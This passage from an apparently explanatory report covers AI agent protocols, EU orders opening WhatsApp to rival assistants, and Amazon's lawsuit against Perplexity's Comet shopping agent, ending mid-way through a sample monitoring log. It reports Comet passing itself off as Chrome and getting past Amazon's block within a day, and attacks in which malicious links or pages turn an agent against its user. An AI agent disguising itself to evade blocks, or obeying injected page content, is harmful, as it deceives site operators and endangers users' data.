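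A2A's speed advantage on complex questions was modest. In a random pair of runs, one from each version, A2A would be faster about 65 percent of the time. The A2A version also needed more than twice as much code. Dobrovolskyi says the hybrid matched the winner at every level, but on medium questions it took 34.8 seconds and MCP took 30.3.

The experiment mainly compares one agent with five, not one protocol with another. Five agents that used MCP tools and passed work to each other without A2A would probably save much of the same money. The result may also change with a model that handles long records more cheaply, or when the agents run on different companies' computers and network delays add to A2A's time.

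### A valid message with the wrong meaning

These timings don't show whether two agents mean the same thing. Suppose a landlord's agent orders a dishwasher from a supplier's agent, and the reply includes `"delivery_date": "2026-12-18"`. The supplier uses this field for the day a machine leaves its warehouse. The landlord's agent reads it as the arrival date and books a plumber for that Friday, three days before the dishwasher arrives.

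Every technical check would pass, because the message follows the protocol and 18 December is a valid date. An adapter would copy the date unchanged, and if the other protocol called the field "arrival_date", the translation would make the mistake harder to spot. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of the same problem with a field such as "deadline". The IETF's common exchange formats for instant messaging mostly avoided this problem, because people read the messages and could ask what a friend meant.

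In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined whether 18 protocols gave agents ways to ask for clarification, keep a shared context and verify that both sides understand a request or result the same way. Most protocols handled delivery and format well but left these three tasks to the developers of each agent. MCP explicitly supported none of them. A2A was one of the few exceptions, with full marks for clarification and context and partial marks for verification.

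The scores come from the researchers' reading of the specifications, not from tests of working agents. Some of the 18, such as a mathematical model of how robots agree on their positions, are hardly rivals to A2A. The general finding is still convincing, because the protocols companies use most do little to define what the words inside a message mean.

A2A's support for clarification helps only if an agent notices that it should ask. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request to book a flight to Springfield. Several American towns have that name, and a language model can detect the ambiguity and ask which one is meant. The agents have no such cue with "delivery date", because each has an interpretation that makes sense. The landlord's agent would have to restate the date in other words ("so the machine will be in the flat on Friday?") or check it against the carrier's schedule.

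### A few shared building blocks

Sharma, de Vos and colleagues want agents to connect without everyone adopting one protocol. They make this case in *Position* (2026), the current version of their 2025 paper *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*. They also distrust adapters, which break when a protocol changes, give attackers another target and become harder to maintain as protocols multiply. Language models may make adapters nearly effortless to write, but someone still has to keep them secure.

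They propose four building blocks from existing web technology. Agents would send messages over HTTP, as browsers do. Each would publish an "interaction document" explaining what information it needs and what it returns. Ordinary web sessions and databases would keep track of conversations. Agents would have web addresses and describe their abilities at a standard location, where search engines could find them.

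The researchers added these functions to A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol and Agora with about 200 lines of code each, and agents on different protocols could then find and work with each other. The changes added 1.2 milliseconds to an A2A agent's response and 3 milliseconds to an Agent Communication Protocol agent's, compared with the 3.3 seconds the model took to write its answer. Connecting protocols can therefore take little code and add little delay when one team may edit all of them. The experiment doesn't show whether the protocols' owners would accept the changes, or whether companies would give each other's agents access.

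The main objection is that such a minimal standard leaves room for ambiguity. An interaction document can be plain prose in any form, and Sharma and colleagues expect agents to ask questions if an ambiguity makes an exchange fail. But the dishwasher order does not fail until Monday, so no failure prompts the agents to ask before then.

Experiments on agents that use tools suggest that such silent errors are common. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent deliberately altered requests to commercial services from 27 companies. One people-search service found 28,417 people under the job level "vp" but none under "vice_president", and gave no error. Across the services, when a rule was written in a form that software could check, such as a list of permitted words, the service returned a proper error in all 111 cases. When the rule was stated only in a sentence, 44 of 61 bad requests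 returned a normal-looking but wrong result. Language models noticed such failures in only 12 percent of cases and never repaired them.

The same study also partly supports Sharma and colleagues. Models used the permitted words correctly about nine times in ten when a description listed all of them in prose, but failed on all 88 attempts when the description gave only examples. A complete prose document can therefore work well, and another agent can answer questions that a search service cannot.

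Moving the list of permitted words into the machine-readable description cut the failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. That change would not help the landlord, because the dispatch date and the arrival date are both valid dates. The supplier would need to give each date its own field and define both.

Writing such definitions into a universal standard would be difficult. Yuan and colleagues recall that KQML and FIPA-ACL, agent languages from the 1990s and early 2000s, relied on formal shared vocabularies that proved hard to maintain and too rigid for changing uses. Appliance suppliers could more easily agree on what their own dates mean and publish those definitions in the interaction documents. The protocol could then stay minimal, but an agent would still need to identify which industry's definitions apply to each message.

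## European orders to open WhatsApp

Two agents that interpret every field the same way still can't exchange messages if either operator refuses. Regulators can sometimes overrule such a refusal. European regulators have told Meta to open WhatsApp to competing messengers, under the 2022 Digital Markets Act, and to competing AI assistants, under a June 2026 order.

### What the Digital Markets Act asks of a large messenger

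The EU's Digital Markets Act places duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission designates. In September 2023 the Commission designated Meta for WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, among other services. Article 7 then required Meta to make the basic functions of both messengers work, free of charge, with any other messaging service that operates or plans to operate in the EU and asks for a connection.

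The duty grows over four years. It first covered text messages, images, voice messages, videos and other files sent between two people, and Meta had until March 2024 to prepare. It expanded to group chats in September 2025, two years after the designation, and is due to cover voice and video calls in September 2027. Meta has to open a function only if it offers that function to its own users.

Meta must also publish a "reference offer" with the technical details and terms of connection. Once another service makes a reasonable request, Meta has three months to get the connection working. Meta can take measures against a service that would endanger WhatsApp's security, as long as the measures are strictly necessary and Meta justifies them. Under such a rule, AOL's concern about passwords in 1999 could have justified setting conditions for Microsoft's messenger, but probably not blocking it.

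### Encryption between two companies' apps

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. Article 7 requires a connection to preserve the level of security that WhatsApp gives its own users, including this encryption. That makes connecting harder than it was in AOL's day, because a server between two networks can't read the messages and so can't translate them. Instead, each app has to produce messages that the other understands, and both have to encrypt them in the same way.

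In March 2024, Meta explained that outside services connecting to WhatsApp should use the Signal Protocol, which WhatsApp already used to encrypt messages, or show that another method is equally secure. Suppose Marta uses a small messenger and wants to write to Jonas on WhatsApp. Her app puts the text into WhatsApp's message format, encrypts it for Jonas's phone and sends it to Meta's server, which passes it on unread. The app also presents a token from Marta's provider to prove who she is. If she sends a photo, her provider stores the encrypted file, and Jonas's phone fetches it through a relay that Meta runs.

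In the basic version of this design, Marta's app connects directly to WhatsApp's servers, as Trillian connected to AIM's, except that she needs no WhatsApp account. Her provider can instead put its own server in between, which is closer to federation. The encryption protects the message only in transit. Meta warned that it could not promise what another company's app would do with a message after decrypting it, and the same uncertainty applies to any connection between separately made apps.

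Each partner must follow Meta's design. If a second gatekeeper published a different one, a small messenger would need to support both, just as a shop would with two commerce protocols. In 2023 the IETF set up the More Instant Messaging Interoperability (MIMI) working group to develop a common method. MIMI builds on Messaging Layer Security, an IETF standard for encrypting group conversations.

In MIMI's design, one provider's server acts as the hub for each conversation. If Marta starts a group with Jonas and a friend on a third service, her provider hosts it, and the other two providers pass their users' messages to the hub. The hub puts messages in order and forwards them without reading them. The encrypted content follows a common format, so every app can distinguish text, reactions and replies.

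MIMI resembles the IETF's messaging work of 20 years earlier, which produced a common format that AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo ignored. This time a law requires at least one very large operator to connect. But Article 7 doesn't require Meta to use MIMI, and WhatsApp connected its first partners through Meta's own interface.

### Few messengers have asked

In November 2025, 20 months after the first deadline, Meta announced WhatsApp's connections to two small messengers, BirdyChat and Haiket. The connections covered messages and files between two people, and Meta said group chats would follow when its partners were ready to support them.

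WhatsApp users in Europe have to opt in to "third-party chats". Meta began showing them a notice in the app's settings that explained how to do this, and they can opt out at any time. The law leaves this choice to users, so Meta can hardly switch everyone on by default, but requiring users to opt in limits what a small messenger gains. If Marta has 40 friends on WhatsApp and one in 20 has opted in, she can reach two of them through her own messenger but has to keep WhatsApp for the other 38.

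Larger competitors had little interest in connecting to WhatsApp. Signal and Threema, two messengers that compete on privacy, had said that doing so would weaken the protection they gave their users. Their users can also install WhatsApp alongside the other app, and many people already have it.

In the 1990s and 2000s, large messaging operators kept smaller ones out. Article 7 of the EU's Digital Markets Act takes that power away from WhatsApp, but the networks have stayed mostly separate because hardly any messenger of comparable size wants to join, and WhatsApp users must opt in before people on other services can message them. A right to connect seems most useful to services that already have users on the network they want to join, as AI assistants did on WhatsApp.

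### Meta shuts out other companies' assistants

AI assistants entered WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API, which lets a company's computers exchange messages with WhatsApp users, for example to answer questions about a hotel booking. Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. In *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, Schrepel (2026) takes the history from the Commission's decision. The assistant Luzia launched on WhatsApp in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in the autumn of 2024, ChatGPT that December and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta did not charge for the assistants' replies.

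On 15 October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to bar the makers of "large language models, generative AI platforms, or general-purpose AI assistants" (TechRadar, quoted in Gruber 2025). New assistants could not join from that day, and existing ones had to leave by 15 January 2026. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed, as did other businesses such as online travel agents.

Meta said the assistants burdened its systems and support teams. ProcessOne, the company behind ejabberd, the software WhatsApp was originally built on, thought the more likely reason was control. It contrasted WhatsApp with Discord, a chat service that had no AI ambitions of its own and raised its limits to accommodate the image generator Midjourney.

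Italy's competition authority acted first, imposing temporary measures on Meta in December 2025. The Commission opened its own investigation the same month and sent Meta formal objections in February 2026. According to SCL, the objections left out Italy because its authority had already acted. On 4 March Meta let the assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission said in April that the fee seemed to exclude them just as the ban had, and PPC Land reports that it extended its case to Italy at the same time. Meta then offered free access for one month from 13 May while the two sides discussed a settlement.

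Instead of settling, the Commission ordered Meta on 9 June to give assistants the access to WhatsApp they had before 15 October 2025, on the same terms and free of charge. Meta had five working days to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover.

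The Commission based the order on general competition law, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, rather than on the Digital Markets Act. Article 7 of the Act would have been little help, because it gives rights to other messaging services, and OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be a contact inside WhatsApp. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* suggests that urgency also influenced the choice. The law firm notes that the Commission had used its power to issue temporary orders only once since gaining it in 2004, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

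### Necessity, technical strain and the fee

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected three of Meta's arguments: that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. All the findings are provisional, because a temporary order requires only that Meta appears at first sight to have broken the law and that waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm.

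Meta had a reasonable case on the first point, because people can use ChatGPT or Copilot in a browser or a dedicated app. Meta might have won on that basis under an older line of European judgments, which began in 1998 with *Bronner*. In that case, a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery service. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company could refuse to share what it had built unless, among other conditions, the other company could not do without it.

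In February 2025 the same court limited that rule in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. If a company developed a platform for others to use, a rival no longer has to prove that it cannot do without the platform. The Commission put WhatsApp's business interface in this category because Meta had built it for other companies and had let assistants use it. The Commission therefore stated in its decision that "access does not need to be indispensable".

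Schrepel calls this route new. He compared the decision with 108 earlier decisions and judgments about access to a dominant company's facilities or supplies. In earlier cases where a dominant company had cut off an existing customer, regulators and courts considered the previous supply but still applied the stricter rules on refusing to supply. In Meta's case, the earlier access determined which rules applied.

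AOL published a protocol for outsiders and then cut off Prodigy. Under the Commission's reasoning, a dominant company that did the same in Europe today could not defend itself by arguing that outsiders could have built their own network.

This reasoning gives a company a reason to charge for an interface from the first day, or never to open it, because it may be unable to close it again. The Commission replied that Meta "has already made the business and investment decision to grant access", so the order could not discourage that investment. That answers Meta's case, but a company that has yet to decide could still be discouraged.

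Meta's argument about technical strain was weaker. An assistant probably does send more messages per user than a hotel does, and AOL similarly complained that Microsoft's messenger drained its resources. But Meta could have limited the number of messages, and instead it banned a type of product regardless of how much traffic it produced. It had also carried assistants' messages since 2023 and offered in March 2026 to carry them again for a fee, which suggests that its systems could cope. Ribera, the Commissioner in charge of competition, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the order requires Meta only to return to what it had been doing, with no new engineering.

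A fee could in principle have paid for the extra load. Meta's fee ranged from 4.90 to 13.23 euro cents per message, depending on the recipient's country. An assistant that sends a user ten replies a day sends 300 a month, which would cost its maker 14.70 to 39.69 euros. A paid ChatGPT plan costs about 20 dollars a month, and many people use assistants without paying. A small company would therefore have lost money on nearly every regular user, unless it could make the assistant answer in fewer, longer messages.

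Meta AI's rivals would have had to pay this fee on top of the cost of running their models. Ribera said that the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors", though Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, noted that she gave no details. The arithmetic supports Ribera's claim but does not show that the right price is zero, and Schrepel points out that the Commission had never set a zero price in an order of this kind before. The decision leaves open what fee Meta could lawfully charge, so that question may return when the investigation ends.

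### Meta's appeal and ChatGPT's return

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" for the business version of WhatsApp. It objected that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product free. The objection is partly fair, because OpenAI can afford to pay and hotels do pay for some of their messages. But Meta had decided in 2024 not to charge for the assistants' replies, and the order also protects small companies such as Luzia. Ribera said that half the companies that had complained were American AI companies.

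Meta appealed the Commission's interim order to the General Court of the European Union in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. Ferrari and Hirst (2026), in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, expect the appeal to test the Commission's rare use of temporary orders. An appeal does not by itself suspend a Commission decision. If Meta wins, the judgment could also settle whether the Commission was right to extend the Android Auto ruling to a messaging app.

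The Decoder has since reported that ChatGPT is back on WhatsApp in Europe, which is good evidence that Meta has complied, at least for its best-known rival. OpenAI is also launching ChatGPT on Kakao's messenger in South Korea and on Viber in other markets. Those launches slightly support Meta's argument that assistants have other ways to reach people. They also suggest that OpenAI thinks it is worth offering ChatGPT in messengers even though it has a popular app of its own.

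### What Europe did differently from the FCC

AOL could comply with the FCC's January 2001 condition by not offering the video messaging it covered. The June 2026 order required Meta to act within days and specified both the access it had to provide and the price. The order did not depend on other companies' cooperation, whereas the FCC's condition partly did.

The European Commission also acted sooner than the FCC. AOL first blocked Microsoft's messenger in July 1999, and the FCC decided a year and a half later, in response to a merger. The Commission intervened less than eight months after Meta changed its terms and less than five months after existing assistants had to leave WhatsApp. Both regulators feared that a young market would tip. Ribera warned that without the order the market for assistants "could have tipped, as we saw in digital markets in the past".

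The FCC's similar forecast about AOL turned out to be wrong, and it relied on a network effect that assistants, like personal agents, mostly lack. Meta's advantage is that its assistant is in an app people open many times a day, so they may never try another assistant. That advantage does not grow by itself as a network effect does. The Commission could therefore be wrong about the market tipping and still be right that Meta was using WhatsApp to help Meta AI.

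A mistaken temporary order would also be easier to undo than a mistaken permanent rule. If the Commission eventually clears Meta, Meta will have lost up to three years of fees. If the Commission had waited and then found against Meta, assistants that relied on WhatsApp might already have closed, as iCAST and Tribal Voice did before the FCC decided.

The largest difference is that the FCC regulated only a future AOL product and left the company's existing text service closed. Both European measures apply to the WhatsApp service that people already use, which is the source of WhatsApp's dominance. They came too late to prevent that dominance, which the Commission says has existed since at least January 2023.

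However, existing services are not always quick to open. Meta could readmit assistants in days because the interface, the format and the users were already in place, and the assistants needed only its permission. Two small messengers were not connected to WhatsApp until 20 months after the first deadline, because engineers on both sides had to build an encrypted link. In July 2026 the Commission told Google to give competing assistants equal access to features of Android phones, and gave it until August 2027 to make most of the changes.

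### People, assistants and other agents

The dispute over assistants concerns programs that reach people through a messenger. If Ana has one of OpenAI's dots and Ben has Meta's Muse, the order helps OpenAI offer Ana an assistant on WhatsApp, but it doesn't require Meta to let her dot contact Ben's Muse. Article 7 doesn't clearly require this either, because it covers messages between "individual end users" and was written with people in mind. It is unclear whether that wording covers a dot writing from Ana's own account on a connected messenger.

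The Commission's reasoning could still extend to agents. If a company built a platform where other companies' agents could find its users' agents, attracted thousands of outside agents, and then shut them out, European regulators could treat that as they treated Meta's change of terms. They would first have to show that the company was dominant, which would be hard while several companies offer personal agents and none is far ahead. It would be easier against the owner of an established shop, phone system or messenger that other companies want their agents to use, because regulators have often already examined such owners' market power.

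## Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity's shopping agent

A regulator can order an operator to open its service, but an AI agent may not need that order, because it can use the operator's website as a customer would, without a special interface. If agents can do this everywhere, walled gardens are little threat to them, and instant messaging is a poor guide to their future. Samuele Marro and Philip Torr of the University of Oxford argue roughly this in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*. Amazon has been trying since August 2025 to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of its online shop, and the dispute tests Marro and Torr's argument in a way that benchmarks cannot.

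### A universal adapter

Companies keep their platforms closed partly to retain users and partly because engineers have to build each connection and repair it whenever either service changes. As a result, many useful connections never get built.

Marro and Torr think language models have nearly removed the expense of converting between services' data formats. Given descriptions of two services' data, a model can work out that "surname" in one means the same as "last_name" in the other and write conversion code that handles every later exchange. An early system called RestGPT read a web service's documentation and wrote the Python code to call it. A private format therefore protects its owner much less than it did when a newcomer needed a team of engineers to work around it.

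Some platforms publish no interface for programs, but an agent can still use them by reading the page, planning what to do, filling in forms and pressing buttons. Older automation scripts broke when the page layout changed, whereas a model can look for the "Buy" button in its new place. Marro and Torr conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent can do anything on a computer that a person can. A platform that wants human visitors then can't keep agents out just by refusing them an interface, and connection between services becomes "effectively unavoidable".

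Marro and Torr's main evidence is WebArena, which tests agents on website tasks. The best success rate rose from 8.87 percent in March 2023 to 71.6 percent in January 2026, compared with 78.24 percent for people. Agents have probably closed the rest of the gap since then. But WebArena uses copies of websites, run by researchers, that don't try to keep agents out. The scores are therefore good evidence that an agent can use a shop built for people, but almost no evidence about a shop whose owner is trying to detect agents. Marro and Torr do mention that models are getting better at CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. They also mention newer defences, such as a product from the internet company Cloudflare that leads suspected crawlers through decoy pages full of nonsense.

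Marro and Torr concede that a malicious page can trick an agent into giving away a password, that an agent can misread a field and corrupt data without anyone noticing, and that people who merely watch an automated system are slow to step in when it fails. Most importantly here, they concede that lock-in could return at the level of the agents. A widely used agent can bargain with the services it visits, and its owner may favour the ones that pay. If half of a country's shoppers bought their kettles through one agent, kettle makers would depend on its owner much as they now depend on large shops.

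They regard all of this as work for engineers and lawmakers rather than a reason to stop. They also agree that agents should respect the same fees, limits and contracts as human developers. This concedes more than they seem to notice, because an agent that respects contracts has to stay out of any shop whose contract forbids agents, even if it is technically able to use the site.

### What Comet did on Amazon

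Perplexity, an AI startup, released its Comet browser in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer, like Google Chrome, but includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026) described how the Assistant shops in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. A user who has logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant for an item, such as a box of coffee filters. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for moving around the site. The browser then requests the next page from Amazon, as it would if the user had clicked.

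The two companies had already quarrelled over an earlier product. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) wrote that in November 2024 Perplexity had placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts of its own, which could make returns difficult for those customers. By Amazon's account, Perplexity stopped and promised not to use agents in Amazon's store without an agreement. With Comet, each customer uses their own account, but Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's agents were not welcome.

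Amazon noticed Comet in its shop in early August 2025. A browser sends a user-agent string with each request, a short text that identifies the program to the website. Amazon complained that Comet presented itself as Chrome and asked Perplexity to identify the Assistant openly. Perplexity refused, and Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August. According to Amazon's later complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the barrier within 24 hours. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity deliberately altered the user-agent string in response.

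After two more approaches to Perplexity's chief executive in September, Kaba sent a letter on 31 October demanding that Comet's agents leave or identify themselves. He gave Perplexity until five o'clock the following Monday. Amazon sued in November.

Kaba's first reason was that the agent might miss the best price or fail to offer customers the option of adding an item to a delivery they already expected. The second was that it might endanger customers' data, since Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details, and security researchers had reported ways to use Comet against its user. In one, a single click on a malicious link let an attacker use the Assistant to steal data.

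Perplexity replied that login details stayed on the user's computer and never reached its servers, as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported. Perplexity also said Amazon cared more about serving advertisements than about making shopping easier. This is probably partly right, because an agent that goes straight to the requested product does not look at advertisements on the way. Amazon also had its own shopping agents, including Buy For Me, which lets people shop across brands without leaving Amazon's app.

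### Who enters Amazon's computers

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and on a similar California law. Under the part of the CFAA that Amazon used, a company can sue someone who intentionally accesses its computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. The company must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon counted the cost of the hours its staff had spent detecting and blocking Comet, which was much more than $5,000.

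Amazon's best precedent was Facebook's 2016 win against Power Ventures. Power's website showed people their contacts from many social networks on a single page, much as Trillian had done for messaging networks. As part of a promotion, Power also caused messages to be sent to its users' friends on Facebook, and it carried on after Facebook told it to stop. Power's users had given it permission, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could still withdraw Power's access. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before Amazon's case.

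Perplexity argued that customers may choose the software they shop with, and that software acting on a customer's instructions has the same rights as the customer. On this view, an agent only carries out the user's intentions. Perplexity told the court that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a buyer's address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store.

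Amazon answered that the Assistant, unlike Safari, decides where to click next, with instructions from Perplexity's servers. Perplexity had described it as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". Amazon argued that by directing the Assistant, Perplexity was itself accessing Amazon's store.

At the hearing in June 2026, Judge Eric Tung used an analogy closer to Amazon's, saying that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then goes in. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy, according to Stockopedia.

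### The rulings of 2026

The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, sided with Amazon on 9 March, though she had indicated at a hearing that the question was close. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of those accounts until the case was decided. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit had paused the order, which was due to take effect that day.

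On 4 August a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges lifted the order altogether. Judge Smith reasoned that the CFAA punishes a person or company that enters a computer, and that the Assistant is a tool, so the question was whether Perplexity used it to enter Amazon's computers. He concluded that the customer entered them, with the Assistant's help, because Perplexity's servers exchanged data only with the customer's browser, and only the browser communicated with Amazon. To describe how the data travelled, he quoted the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group had filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

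He was also cautious because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts read its ambiguities in favour of the accused. If Perplexity broke the law by shopping on Amazon, customers who asked it to buy something might be guilty of helping.

The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's expert had described several security risks, but only one involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon's. Perplexity said it had fixed the problems. Amazon also claimed that the Assistant made shopping worse, but customers had chosen to use it and might not blame Amazon for its mistakes.

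The ruling is weakest in its treatment of Power Ventures. Judge Smith distinguished that case partly because the court there had assumed, without discussing the point, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. That is accurate, but it leaves both the older rule and the new one in place with little guidance on when each applies. Amazon stressed this in its request for a rehearing. According to MLex (2026), it also warned that website owners would lose the power to set terms for "potentially destructive" agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court denied the request on 10 September.

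Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called the trial judge's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents, and EFF welcomed the reversal. The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and did not establish a general right to send agents into online shops. It left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's site, and whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. In a footnote, it said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

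### Microsoft's method, 26 years later

Perplexity got into Amazon much as Microsoft got into AIM in 1999. Each company's software passed for a program that the operator already accepted, used the customer's own account, and regained access within about a day of being blocked. AOL and Amazon both objected that customers' passwords were at risk. They also had a commercial reason to object, since they earned money from people looking at AOL's windows and Amazon's pages.

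The CFAA was already broad enough in 1999 to cover ordinary commercial computers. On Judge Smith's reasoning, though, Microsoft would have had an even stronger defence than Perplexity. MSN Messenger sent only what its user typed, and sent it straight to AOL's servers without going through Microsoft's. A court would probably have concluded, as Microsoft said at the time, that the users, not Microsoft, were accessing AIM.

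The technical contest has changed more than the legal arguments. Amazon's website has to work in browsers that Google, Apple and others write, so Amazon cannot do what AOL did and check that the connecting program is its own. It can look for behaviour that seems unlike a person's, but whenever it mistakes a person for an agent, it turns away a real customer. Amazon has closer to the control AOL had in its own phone app, because it writes both the app and the server software, but relying on the app alone would mean giving up sales on the web.

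This supports Marro and Torr better than the WebArena scores do, because the website's owner was trying to keep an agent out. Models should also make repairs easier than they were for Microsoft's developers, because an agent that reads the page can often cope with a new layout without a new version. This ability helps much less if the website recognises the agent and refuses to serve the page.

### Amazon blocks Muse

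Amazon soon tried that on Meta, a larger company, and began blocking its agent, Muse, on the evening of 20 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. People who used Muse to shop saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions of use they had agreed to.

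Amazon's complaints about Muse were nearly the same as those about Comet. It said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Meta had said at the launch that Muse used passwords from secure storage without being able to see them. Meta's statement addresses the concern that the agent will leak a password, but not the objection that Meta now stores it.

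Muse did not announce itself, so Amazon must have recognised it some other way. One likely clue is that Muse's requests come from the cloud, while Comet's come from the customer's home or office, like any other browser's. Websites can often tell a data centre's address from a household's, so a cloud-based agent can be much easier to block than Comet even if it is just as good at using a shop.

Where the browser runs could matter in court too. Perplexity won because its own computers never communicated with Amazon's. When Muse opens a product page, the request comes from a machine that Meta supplies, and the same is true of OpenAI's dots. Amazon could argue that Meta itself is accessing its store. Meta could reply that a customer who gives orders to a cloud computer is still the one shopping. The August ruling supports parts of both arguments. It would be odd if a customer's right to use an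 agent depended on where the browser was running, but the word "access" in the CFAA requires a court to consider that kind of detail.

Amazon has turned to contract law. On 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The panel limited its ruling to the facts before it, so the accusation could be serious for Perplexity if it concerns how Comet reaches Amazon.

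A contract claim avoids the question of who entered whose computer. Amazon's customers accept its conditions when they open an account, and those conditions require agents to identify themselves. But Amazon is suing Perplexity rather than the customers who agreed to the conditions, so it would presumably have to show that Perplexity was also bound by them or wrongly led customers to break them. Amazon could also act against the customers, for instance by closing their accounts, but that would penalize people for buying from it.

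Amazon spokeswoman Lara Hendrickson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an app that takes orders in its own name, as Perplexity did in 2024. It fits Comet less well, because Comet's users order from their own Amazon accounts and Amazon delivers to them as usual.

### Capability and permission

On the evidence so far, Marro and Torr are right about what agents can do. Comet could use a shop that offered it no interface, and Amazon's first barrier stopped it for less than a day. The dispute hardly involved translation between data formats, the other half of their argument, because Comet read the same pages as people do.

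Their conclusion that a closed interface no longer protects a platform does not fit Amazon well. Amazon is protected mainly by its power to decide whose requests to answer and which customers to keep, not by the difficulty of using its website, which it has spent years making easy. Better models do not change that power. The August ruling does not change it either, because it stopped Amazon from using one law against Perplexity but did not require Amazon to serve Comet. European regulators required Meta to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp, but no US authority has given Amazon a similar order.

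Requiring permission also gives developers an incentive to disguise their agents. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves so that it can monitor them and restrict the ones that cause harm, which is reasonable. But the same identification lets it block them all, and according to the August opinion, an honest user-agent string would have allowed Amazon to do so. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well. Dots, whose requests OpenAI signs, would then be blocked, while an agent that passes for Chrome might still get through.

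Marro and Torr propose that each agent carry a signed document listing what it may do on a site and how often, with separate software checking every action against it. A shop could then admit an agent limited to ten purchases a day and refuse one that copies its whole catalogue. They warn that without such a system, website owners may resort to blanket bans. The proposal would help shops that want agents but fear abuse, though it would do little for those that object to losing their advertising and direct relationship with customers, because well-behaved agents cause those losses too.

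Even if Perplexity won completely, the agent-level lock-in that Marro and Torr fear would remain. Amazon could afford to pay an agent's owner to send shoppers to Amazon first, but small shops, which gain the most from an agent that can buy anywhere, probably could not.

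## What monitoring tools can see of traffic between agents

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves so that it can monitor them, but it can monitor them only in its own shop. Many tasks pass through several companies, and a mistake made at one may be discovered at another. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent passes the request to a booking agency's agent, which passes it to an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. To claim a refund, she has to find out which of the three agents made the mistake.

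### One booking in four logs

A monitor, meaning any software that records or checks what agents do, can sit in four places: inside an agent, at the gateway of the organisation that uses it, with the operator of the platform an agent runs on, or at the registry where agents look for each other. Suppose the user is an employee whose travel program sends its traffic through her employer's gateway, and the agency's agent runs on a cloud platform. The four logs of an invented booking might contain these entries:

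```
Inside the employee's travel program
09:00:02  request from employee: "cheap flight to Oslo on Friday"
09:00:05  plan: find a booking agent, ask for the lowest fare
09:00:09  sent to agency: "cheap flight to Oslo on Friday"
09:01:40  received ticket: business class, 640 euros, no refund

At her employer's gateway
09:00:09  travel program to agency: SendMessage, opens task T1
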